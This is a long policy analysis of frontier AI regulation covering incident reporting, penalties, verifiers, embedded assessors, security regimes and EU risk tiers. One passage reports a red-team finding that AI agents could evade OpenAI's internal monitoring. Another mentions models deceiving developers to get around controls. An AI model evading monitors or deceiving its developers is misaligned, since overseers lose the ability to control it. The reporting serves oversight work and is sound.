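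The change to 72 hours took only seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, which compares the June draft with the FRONTIER Act. But a shorter deadline helps only if companies agree on what they have to report. Khan mentions a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, under which the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The FRONTIER Act's July text is fairly specific. According to Rep. Trahan's office, critical safety incidents include unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A company could still argue that it never lost control of an agent that entered another firm's server.

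Some of the penalties could be large enough to change how much a developer spends on security, while others are too small. The developer in the earlier security example was about $94 million better off spending $53 million on security than the $190 million that was best for society. A fine makes the higher spending worthwhile for the developer only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it is more than $94 million. A single $1 million penalty is too small even if the developer is certain to pay it. A penalty of $1 million a day for a year would total $365 million, which is enough if the chance of paying it is above 26%. An EU fine of 3% on a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, which is enough if the chance is at least 16%.

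A developer can be fined only if it has broken a rule. Under SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, so one that promises modest security and delivers it may owe nothing. The FRONTIER Act's July text would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and those requirements could matter more than the size of the fine.

Other proposals reserve the heaviest penalties for companies that defy an order. The July text allows penalties of $10 million per violation per day for breaching an emergency order, and makes wilful breaches a crime. A House bill described in *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would set penalties of $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. It would also make companies preserve the model's weights and activity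 records after certain incidents so investigators could work out what happened.

Federal law could also remove state enforcers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft would have blocked state laws aimed at AI model development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but thought this clause made it worse than nothing. Khan objects that if Congress blocks working state laws before CAISI has its standards and tests, nobody will be enforcing anything for a while. In September, 20 organisations signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asking the Senate to set binding federal standards and leave states free to exceed them. The three main bills now before Congress leave stronger state laws in place.

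### Private verifiers or government evaluators

Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, an annual audit checks whether a large developer follows its own framework. For the very largest developers, an independent verification organisation (IVO) must also judge whether the framework is good enough. The government licenses the IVO, which can see unredacted records at any time and must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

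The distinction matters because a bad plan can pass if an audit is the only check. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposal, under which auditors would test whether a laboratory follows its own framework but not whether its public report is complete or its redactions are justified. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted version with a regulator and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over redactions.

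King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, would rather license verifiers than write technical standards into law, because methods will change. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, adds that competing verifiers can improve their methods and that the government can revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. Both arguments are reasonable, since a test that Congress wrote into law today might be useless in a year.

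Each company hires the verifier that examines it. If two verifiers compete for five possible clients, the more lenient one may win the contract. The June draft would also have made verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, leaving a careless verifier little to fear except losing its licence. Under the July text, Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers are still independent of the industry. A regulator could reduce the problem further by choosing the verifier and billing the company.

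Verifiers would also have to make a judgement that no technical test can settle. The July text defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private firm would therefore decide how much risk of mass death to accept in exchange for a useful coding assistant. Levy and Perl want a public authority to make this kind of decision.

Government evaluators avoid the commercial conflict and can work with classified information. The SAFE AI Act would place them inside companies and require the models it covers to meet government safety standards. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues add that developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties,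 so a company like Hugging Face could seek compensation without waiting for a regulator.

A 2025 Senate bill would instead have put the Energy Department, which already handles nuclear secrets, in charge of evaluation. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would have had 90 days after enactment to start standardised tests, some of them classified.

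Khan thinks that with only about five laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry to do it. This seems right for the most dangerous abilities, if the government can hire the people it needs. The June draft further weakened the case for private assessment, because its audit and transparency sections would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Few firms would train specialists for a market that might end that soon. Private verifiers make more sense if the number of frontier developers grows or political pressure makes government evaluators unreliable.

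### Assessors inside the companies

Some companies have given outside evaluators access before any law required it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members from METR, the organisation that compared companies' safety policies, would get access similar to its employees'. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access.

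OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Deep access has already revealed gaps that no reader of a published safety framework could have found. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. They found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

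The companies still control much of what the public learns. In November METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it thought the details could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but outsiders can't weigh the evidence.

The comparison with bank examiners is also too favourable, because a company can decline to renew a voluntary agreement, while a bank can't ask its examiners to leave. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors one of the most promising suggestions but argued that legislation should require them at every company. Such a law would need more assessors than now exist. Both companies turned to METR, which suggests that few organisations can do this work, and a mistake in METR's methods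 could mislead the public about two leading developers.

### RAND's four options

RAND has compared ways to organise this kind of oversight for security in particular. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and industry. They set out four options:

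- **Government standards.** Congress creates an institute in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models register them, submit security plans and accept inspections, and government hackers test their defences. Penalties rise from a correction plan to a suspension of operations.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** Only developers that want to sell to the government have to meet its security standards, which depend on how sensitive the use is.
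- **Industry certification.** A consortium sets standards, and outside auditors check the companies that join. The consortium can suspend a member and publish its failure.
- **Voluntary cooperation.** Companies regulate themselves, and the government helps with standards, intelligence about threats, staff vetting and tests of their defences.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
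|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are expert judgements. Nobody has tried all four options on AI developers and compared the number of thefts, and RAND doesn't estimate the burden in dollars. Much of the ranking also follows from how the options work, since a law that binds every high-risk developer will cover more of them than a group they can choose not to join.

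The government option's high rating for compliance holds only if the government runs it well. Mitch and colleagues found that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. When one of these is weak, more companies leave gaps in their security. Failures in American health care and defence are reason to take this risk seriously.

The effect of the federal-use option depends on how much a developer wants government business. A company that earns 2% of its revenue from federal contracts might give them up rather than rebuild its data centres. But the option could start sooner, because it requires new purchasing rules rather than an act of Congress.

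RAND leaves the choice to policymakers. If they think frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, strict standards may be worth the burden, and if not, a lighter option may be enough. The strict standards RAND outlines would also sort developers by risk, much as Kelly's plan would sort models.

### Whether fixed costs protect large firms

Critics of regulation often argue that compliance favours the largest companies. Many costs are the same whatever a company's size, so they weigh more heavily on a small one. By the 2021 estimates, a start-up with one exam scorer would pay at least €193,000 to set up a quality management system if it had none, more than the €170,000 its product is worth. A company with 50 such products could spread the same cost over all of them, at about €4,000 each.

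The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as the American frontier laws do with revenue and spending thresholds. A developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's highest tier spends $10 billion on AI over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. If a licensed verifier cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), it would add 0.3% to that developer's spending and 0.03% to that of a rival spending ten times as much. The difference favors the larger company but is unlikely to decide which of them survives.

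Khan's version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Audits and evaluations can act as a "tollbooth" when a start-up grows into a frontier developer, depending on where the threshold is and who pays. A company just below the line might delay a larger model to avoid the cost. Lawmakers can reduce this burden by phasing in duties and charging fees in proportion to revenue. Serious security for model weights would still be expensive, and a small laboratory with a dangerous model needs it as much as a large one does. In that case, the public could reasonably pay part of the cost.

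Large firms can also influence the rules. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it evaluates. Khan warns that an agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. Exempting small firms would not reduce this influence, but open consultation would help, as would testing methods written by people who don't work for the largest developers.

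### Whether approval before release is worth the delay

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro objects to making developers wait for permission. Castro wrote it for the Center for Data Innovation, which also produced the €31 billion estimate. Castro notes that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, while companies develop AI models in months. Castro also rejects the comparison with medicines, because models are closer to software or speech, which Americans don't normally need permission to publish.

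Recent AI reviews have been much shorter than aircraft reviews, whose pace would be absurd for AI. The June executive order allows at most 30 days, and Commerce took 18 days to review Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The comparison between AI and speech is also weaker for an agent that can break into a server than for a program that answers questions.

A review slows development more when researchers have to wait for it before using the new model. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and each review takes two. If its researchers can use the new model during the review, the company still finishes six models in two years and releases each one two months late. If they have to wait for approval before using it to build the next one, the cycle grows to six months and the company finishes only four. The MONITOR Act requires approval for release, so it resembles the first case. The SAFE AI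 Act requires tests before internal deployment, which could produce the second. Some of its supporters would welcome that because they want AI development to slow down.

Staff shortages could make either delay much longer. If five developers each release six models a year, the government has 30 to review. A team that takes six weeks per model and works 48 weeks a year can review eight, so the government needs four teams. With only two, it would finish 16 and leave 14 waiting. OpenAI's proposal avoids the queue by letting a developer release its model if CAISI misses the deadline, and CAISI couldn't block a release anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would have force only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. In this example, the 14 waiting models would come out without a finished evaluation.

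Castro claims that approval adds no safety, partly because American rules can't stop open-weight models from abroad. This limits what approval can achieve, but a delay of a few months still has value, as it does with guarding weights. Castro also argues that the underlying problem is insecure code, which the country should fix. Because that takes time, it is also a reason to delay the most dangerous releases, not just an alternative to delaying them.

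Approval before release would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, because they happened during testing. Outsiders uncovered the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring because they had access to its systems, and they didn't need the power to block a product. Castro supports more money for CAISI's testing and says that the major developers have generally not objected to government access. Much of the safety benefit may therefore come from inspection. The power to refuse approval matters when an inspector finds a serious problem and the company wants to go ahead anyway.

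Officials could also abuse that power. Castro cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War and asks what would have happened if the government could easily have delayed all of the company's releases. A licensing requirement gives officials this leverage over every new model, even if they never formally refuse a licence.

The FRONTIER Act's July text lets a developer release a model without permission, but the Commerce Secretary can restrict it after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary needs a fresh finding to renew it. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The text bars federal officials from restricting a model on these grounds in any other way, which might have ruled out the government's use of export controls in June.

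This arrangement causes less delay than licensing when most models are safe, because only suspect models have to wait. It works badly for open weights, because the government can't recall them once they are published. The government therefore has a much stronger reason to require approval first when a developer plans to publish the weights of a very capable model than when the developer keeps the weights and can switch the model off.

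## The record of mandatory security rules

American authorities required private companies to protect dangerous chemicals, nuclear reactors, military secrets and medical records long before frontier AI existed. The record of these rules is the best available evidence on whether a legal duty makes companies more secure. Most of that evidence is about whether companies followed the rules, with very little on whether the rules prevented harm.

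### How RAND chose its cases

Mitch and colleagues based their four options for AI security partly on case studies of existing American regimes. They count seven, although their overview lists eight.

| Regime | What it protects | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical facility standards | Dangerous chemicals | Facilities holding set quantities, until 2023 |
| Nuclear regulation | Power reactors | Every operator, through its licence |
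| Electricity grid standards | The bulk power system | Companies that generate or carry bulk power |
| Health data rules (HIPAA) | Patients' records | Health care providers, insurers and related firms |
| Industrial security programme | Classified information | Contractors that take on classified work |
| Defence cybersecurity clause | Sensitive military information | Defence contractors that handle it |
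| Federal cloud authorisation (FedRAMP) | Government data | Cloud companies that sell to federal agencies |
| Payment card standard | Card data | Merchants, banks and payment processors |

They chose the cases for variety and because each regime applies mainly to organisations outside government. Cases chosen this way can show how a rule succeeds or fails, but not how often. They also warn against copying these regimes as best practice, because some features may be political compromises.

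The study's 17 interviews, held mainly between January and March 2025, add little to this evidence. Most questions were about which protections AI companies find hardest and how the government could help. Some federal experts were reluctant to talk while a new administration was taking over, and few interviewees worked at an AI company at the time.

The most serious limitation is the lack of public data on how secure the organisations under each regime are, so Mitch and colleagues could not say which approach gives the best security. An auditor can establish that a hospital lacks a required safeguard, but not how many records thieves would have stolen without the rule.

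### Three ways to write a security rule

A prescriptive rule specifies exactly what a company must do. After widespread fraud, the payment card industry wrote its own standard, which details how to control access to a network, requires a precise map of where card data goes, and sets out tests for both. Detailed instructions work here because shops and banks handle much the same data. A merchant that can't follow an instruction may use another measure if it can show that the result is equally secure.

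An outcome-based rule sets the goal and lets the company choose how to reach it. The chemical facility standards had 18 such goals, including deterring theft, controlling access and securing computer systems. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building. A rule requiring a fence would make the university enclose its open campus, even though good locks on that building would protect the chemicals better.

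Under a risk-informed rule, the required protection depends on the threats an organisation faces. The health data rules combine this approach with fixed instructions. A hospital group with millions of digital records should find more threats than a village dentist and adopt stronger protections. But many small health care providers struggled with the required risk assessments because they had no security experts.

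The chemical rules combined two of these methods. They applied only to facilities with more than set quantities of high-risk chemicals, and they required each facility to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan, which officials reviewed. Senator Kelly's plan for AI has a similar structure but uses hazard levels instead of quantities.

The people interviewed disagreed about how much freedom companies should have. One security manager found the prescriptive rules for classified information easier to follow because they were unambiguous. Others thought such rules too rigid, and one expert warned that companies meet the listed requirements and assume they are secure. Flexible rules reduce that danger, but inspectors have to judge whether each plan is good enough, and two inspectors may reasonably disagree.

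Flexible rules can also become outdated. A 2020 review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities in more than ten years, and some facilities thought the guidance no longer applied to them. A goal such as "secure your computer systems" stays valid, but a company needs current advice on how to meet it.

The legal authority for the chemical rules expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce them. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of the facilities. Researchers might have compared security before and after the lapse, but the agency best placed to collect that evidence lost its powers at the same time.

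### What auditors found

In the early years of the health data rules, officials relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. They rarely carried out formal audits, and usually did so only after a complaint or a breach. When they began to audit a sample of organisations on their own initiative, they found that non-compliance was widespread and that many organisations lacked even basic safeguards for electronic records.

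The Defense Department also let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, until a 2019 audit found that those in its sample did not consistently use the required controls. Some had no multifactor login, handled known software flaws badly, or did too little to protect sensitive information. The department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment before they can win certain contracts.

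The audits are strong evidence that self-assessment isn't enough, at least when a company expects nobody to check. They are weaker evidence that outside assessment solves the problem, because the auditors did not compare similar organisations with and without outside assessment. A company might also fix whatever the assessor looks at and neglect the rest.

Outside checks need enough staff. The health data rules cover more than a million organisations, but Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and that at one point only 60 were left, or one for more than 16,000 organisations. Breaches and complaints rose substantially over the same period. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found the audits too narrow to show whether organisations were protecting electronic records effectively.

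Payment card companies partly avoid the staffing problem by using automatic scanners, which probe a merchant's network from outside for known flaws. But independent tests found that some scanners did not reliably detect those flaws, so some merchants received certificates despite serious weaknesses. A faulty certificate may be worse than none if the merchant stops looking for flaws because of it.

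A thorough check can also take too long. The federal programme that authorises cloud services could not keep up with applications, and some agencies used uncertified services instead. A similar delay for AI might lead researchers to work on an unofficial system, where nobody would monitor them.

The electricity grid shows what can happen when standards cannot be enforced. In 1965 a power failure that began in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry responded with voluntary reliability standards, which some companies did not fully follow. The grid's largest blackout came in 2003, and two years later Congress made the standards binding. The industry still drafts them, and federal regulators approve and enforce them.

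The change took 40 years and more than one large blackout. Even then, a 2019 federal review found that the grid's cybersecurity requirements fell short of recognised best practice. A legislature that makes AI companies' existing safety frameworks binding could likewise end up enforcing inadequate standards.

Regulators rarely use their heaviest penalties. Most give a company time to correct a problem and reserve punishment for serious, repeated or wilful violations. This is sensible if the aim is better security, since a fine does not itself correct the problem. But it suggests that AI companies would rarely pay the very large maximum fines in recent bills.

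### Notification laws and identity theft

Researchers need a harm they can count, and places with and without the law, to find out whether a security law reduces harm. They have both with American breach-notification laws, which require a company to tell people when it has lost their personal data, because states adopted these laws at different times and the harm can be counted. Schneier explains in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that the laws make companies bear more of the cost of a breach, which should lead them to spend more on prevention.

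*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2008) compared identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission over several years in states with and without a disclosure law.

Suppose that two states each start with 100 reported thefts per 100,000 people. One adopts a law and its rate rises to 108, while the other has no law and its rate rises to 110. Comparing the first state's rates before and after the law would suggest that the law had failed. But if both states would otherwise have followed the same trend, the law prevented two thefts per 100,000 people, or about 2%.

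Schneier reports that the researchers found a reduction of about this size, averaging 2% from 2002 to 2007. HP Labs' *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008) quotes a draft that found "no statistically significant effect", even after the researchers allowed for income, urbanisation, the strictness of the law and trade between states. The two results are compatible, since random variation could easily produce an average difference of 2%.

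The journal version by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) added data up to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. The earlier 2% figure was for all identity theft, and the 2008 paper estimated that about 30% of known identity thefts came from company breaches. If the laws affected only those thefts, a 2% fall in the total would mean a fall of nearly 7% among them, close to the 6.1% found later.

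Even a small effect could be worthwhile. Identity theft cost American companies and consumers $56 billion in 2005, so preventing 2% of it would save about $1.1 billion a year if the prevented thefts were of average cost.

Some of the study's weaknesses could hide a larger benefit. It counts reported thefts, and a letter about a breach may prompt victims to report thefts they would otherwise have missed. If a law cut thefts by 10% but raised the share that victims report from 20% to 21.8%, reported thefts would fall by only about 2%. A national company may also improve its security everywhere because of one state's law, which would lower thefts in states without a law too.

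Other weaknesses could exaggerate the benefit. A state that passes a notification law may also be fighting identity theft in other ways, for example with more police. The researchers can adjust for some differences between states, but they can't measure all of them.

The laws also differ, so an average effect may hide some that work. A later study by Kesari, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, distinguishes laws by whom companies must notify, who can sue them, and how likely harm must be before they have to notify anyone. Using data since 2000 and a method called synthetic control, it compares each state that adopts a law with a composite of other states that has a similar history, to see whether the two diverge.

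A notification law that lets a company decide a breach is harmless and tell nobody may achieve much less than one that requires a report to the regulator. A more useful question for legislators is therefore which kinds of notification law work, rather than whether such laws work in general.

It is also unclear how notification would change a company's behaviour. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes two mechanisms: companies want to protect their reputation and sales, and they want to avoid lawsuits. Customers may also be able to protect themselves once they know about a breach. The paper calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled".

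These mechanisms may be weaker for a stolen AI model. The public can't cancel a stolen copy of the weights the way a cardholder can cancel a stolen card. Customers may also stay with the developer, because the theft doesn't make the original model any worse. A prompt report would still help the government look for the thief and warn likely targets, and the case for reporting AI thefts rests more on these benefits than on the evidence about identity theft.

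### Two cases from AI companies

Direct evidence from frontier AI companies is even more limited. Two security cases became public in October 2026, and in both cases the company involved found no sign that anyone had taken its weights.

The first was an intrusion into Anthropic by Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in business software made by other firms. Cathedral said the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

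Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contact details and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights, and had already spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

The intrusion took place under a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find flaws, but Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it followed research standards, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Both sides have an interest in how the story is told. Anthropic wants its customers to trust it, while Cathedral sells cybersecurity and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's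 dispute with Anthropic.

Both accounts are consistent with an old lesson from the electricity grid, that one weak part can endanger the rest. Anthropic's own software apparently held up for days, while its suppliers' software failed within hours. Anthropic could have scored well on an audit that covered only the systems holding the weights. But a spy could use salary records and internal messages, which don't contain the model, to work out which employees to bribe or impersonate.

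The second case involved an alleged insider. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the building showed an engineer near the room about six times in September, although the engineer had no authority to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera, which recorded the engineer checking behind the television, according to the FBI.

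Agents arrested the engineer on 9 October. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announces a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, not a charge of espionage. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

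CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports allegations that the engineer had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and was preparing to leave the country. Prosecutors also say that a member of the Saudi military booked a flight for the engineer's wife and son. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, the defence replies that the member of the military is a relative by marriage and the wife left because of a visa problem. The engineer pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

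If the allegations are true, OpenAI's security partly worked. Prosecutors think the engineer planted the device around 28 September, so the company found it within about two days. But the engineer had apparently visited a restricted part of the office several times without anyone intervening. The device could not have copied weights, but it could have recorded researchers discussing a new training method, which a law that protects only weights would not cover.

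Two cases are far too few to show how secure AI companies are. They are also unusual, because a careful intruder would not tell the company what it found, as Cathedral told Anthropic, or leave a physical object behind, as the alleged spy did. Nobody knows what share of serious intrusions companies discover. If they discover half, two known cases suggest about four in total, and if they discover one in twenty, about 40.

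The cases provide even less evidence about the effect of regulation. California's SB 53 had been in force since January, and its cybersecurity provision concerns unreleased weights, which neither company reported losing. But both companies also had strong commercial reasons to protect their weights, so researchers would need to know what they would have done without the law before crediting it.

### Why AI may be different

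The older regimes may also be a poor guide because they deal with different attackers. Payment card rules are mainly meant to stop criminals who want money, while frontier developers must also guard against intelligence services. The rules for classified information are a closer match because they mainly guard against foreign spies, but they bind only companies that want government work.

AI also changes faster. The cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities went more than ten years without an update, and in ten years a developer that finishes a new model every four months would finish 30. Without updates, prescriptive rules would become outdated sooner than flexible ones. But under flexible rules, officials would need to understand each new way of storing and running a model before they could judge a company's plan.

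Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there is little precedent for poor security at an AI company causing serious public harm. The electricity industry learned from blackouts which failures mattered, and Congress acted because of them. The theft of a model might have no visible effect for months, and the eventual damage might be hard to trace to the theft. Lawmakers could therefore wait a long time for an event comparable to the 2003 blackout.

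Security rules are easier to enforce when there are only a few frontier developers. Sixty investigators are far too few to oversee a million health care organisations, but they would give five AI companies 12 each. If the government could find 60 people with the right skills, they could inspect every company in person and review every security plan, which would make outcome-based rules much more practical than they are in health care.

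An AI regime could also collect the evidence that older security regimes lack. Government hackers could attack each developer before the rules took effect and every year afterward, recording how long they took to reach a dummy copy of the weights. Five companies are too few for a reliable statistical comparison, and the hackers' tools would improve from year to year. But the tests would directly measure how hard it is to steal a model, which an audit of passwords and paperwork can't do.

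## The record of risk-tier rules

Hackers can test a security rule by trying to steal what it protects. A risk-tier rule first requires sorting systems into tiers, and it does little good unless companies and officials put the same system in the same tier. Researchers have studied this sorting since before the AI Act passed, but they know far less about what the tiers achieve, because lawmakers postponed or replaced the main duties of the two best-known tier laws before they took effect.

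### How often the tier is unclear

In March 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, the German initiative appliedAI published a classification of 106 AI systems that companies were using. It rated 18% of them high-risk and 42% low-risk, and couldn't decide about the other 40%, which concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. The systems later went into a public collection, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024).

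These figures are now out of date. The systems came mainly from industry and mostly from Germany. The institute acknowledges that the classification didn't apply the exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk.

The largest study since the Act became law is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026). It covers 628 German AI start-ups and 2,451 uses of their products, and classifies each start-up by the tier of its riskiest use. It found no prohibited uses.

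| | appliedAI, 2023 | appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 106 systems | 628 start-ups |
| High-risk | 18% | 23% |
| Lower tiers | 42% | 66% |
| Unclear | 40% | 11% |
| High-risk share if every unclear case were high-risk | 58% | 34% |

The institute leaves out the 69 unclear start-ups and so reports a high-risk share of 25.4%. It concludes that the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk doesn't apply to German start-ups.

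But the Commission estimated the share of applications that would be high-risk, while the institute measured the share of start-ups. The average start-up had about 3.9 uses, so the 559 classified start-ups had roughly 2,180. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk use, about 6.5% of all uses would be high-risk, within the Commission's range. If all their uses were high-risk, the share would be about 25%. The study also did not account for the exemption, which would move some of these uses to a lower tier. The study is good evidence that many start-ups will face the high-risk rules, but it does not show that the Commission's estimate was wrong.

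The fall in unclear cases from 40% to 11% doesn't show that the law became clearer either, because the two studies used different samples and methods. The newer study used a procedure that turns many doubtful cases into definite ones. Five language models read descriptions from company websites and voted on a tier, with ties going to the lower one. Two people then checked each result and, if they disagreed with it, discussed the case and chose the "most reasonable" class.

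The models labelled 197 start-ups high-risk. Human reviewers moved 55 of them to a lower tier and moved none up into the high-risk tier. The models may have missed no high-risk start-ups, but the reviewers may also have overlooked some, because they saw the models' answers first and people tend to find fewer mistakes when checking an answer than when starting from scratch. The institute's 89.6% accuracy figure for the models has the same weakness, since it measures agreement with those reviewers.

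Some of the unclear cases needed only more information to classify. One start-up's software for analysing batteries could be high-risk or low-risk, depending on whether it performs a safety function. Other cases depended on small design choices. Software that plans shifts from predicted customer numbers might be low-risk, but it can easily become high-risk if it uses individual employees' characteristics.

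### Experts and practitioners

A better test of consistency is to give several people the same system and compare their answers. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) did this with five experts and two open-source systems. All five thought the first, a hiring tool, was high-risk. For the second, a segmentation tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one couldn't tell. Its tier depended on a rule about biometric categorisation, the sorting of people by bodily features. Two experts said the documentation alone didn't support applying that rule.

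All ten possible pairs of experts agreed about the hiring tool, but only three of the ten pairs agreed about the other system. The disagreement matters because a company can sell a high-risk system if it does the required work but can't sell a prohibited one at all. Two systems are too few to estimate how often experts disagree, but the result fits the broader pattern, in which people recognise the examples lawmakers had in mind and struggle to classify other systems.

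An expert's profession can also affect which systems they classify as high-risk. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and colleagues (2023), working from the first draft of the Act, found that the computer scientists on their team spotted some high-risk systems that the lawyer missed, and vice versa.

Most companies won't have such a team for every product. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) studied 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. The employees answered a series of questions in a web tool, which then assigned a risk tier. The researchers watched 11 of them classify AI projects from their own work, and the other 67 used the tool alone.

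Twenty-one of those 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the same one, which asks whether another EU law covers the product and requires an outside assessment. Answering it can require knowing the scope and procedures of some 20 other laws. In the observed group, several people misread the list of bans because they thought about how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was intended for. Only half of those who answered a follow-up questionnaire felt confident using the tool without help.

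The study measured difficulty and confidence, not accuracy. Some of the 46 who reported no difficulty may have chosen the wrong tier without noticing. That could easily happen with "safety component", which the Act defined differently from EU machinery law. An engineer who knew the machinery definition might have confidently used it instead.

### What companies told the Bertelsmann study

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, asked organisations how they were coping with the whole AI Act. They held 15 interviews in September and October 2025, most lasting 38 to 55 minutes, and a workshop with 15 participants in October. They deliberately chose people from a mix of small firms, large firms and civil society groups, in fields including banking, health care, manufacturing and cars. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and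 the German AI Association supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks.

Companies generally supported a risk-based law but struggled to decide whether a system was high-risk, produce the documentation, and work out who was responsible when several companies had contributed to a product. They also complained of overlapping laws with conflicting definitions. Reported reactions included avoiding high-risk products and "calculated non-compliance", which presumably means breaking the rules because it is cheaper than following them.

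Civil society groups defended the Act and wanted loopholes closed, especially those for biometric surveillance. They warned that "simplification" could weaken people's rights. Both sides agreed that the Act needed timely guidance and standards.

Hacker and colleagues propose moving more of the high-risk rules into existing industry-specific laws and creating a separate EU instrument for AI in employment. They also recommend clearer duties for companies that modify general-purpose models, a later start for the high-risk requirements, and stable funding to help small firms and civil society take part. They describe these changes as clarification rather than deregulation.

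The industry proposal makes sense for a medical device, whose maker already deals with specialists. It would help less with a hiring tool, which can be used in any industry, and this may be why employment needs its own law. That law would still have to define which tools it covers, so companies would face a similar problem classifying their tools.

Interviews are useful for finding common problems but poorly suited to measuring how common they are. If the researchers had picked 15 companies at random, a problem affecting one company in five would have a 96% chance of coming up at least once, compared with 54% for a problem affecting one in twenty. They didn't pick at random, so nobody can use the number of complaints to estimate the share of European companies affected.

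The high-risk duties also hadn't taken effect, so what companies said about costs and abandoned products was mostly prediction. Companies that want lighter rules have a reason to predict the worst. The interviews also couldn't show how many people the duties would protect.

### The European postponement

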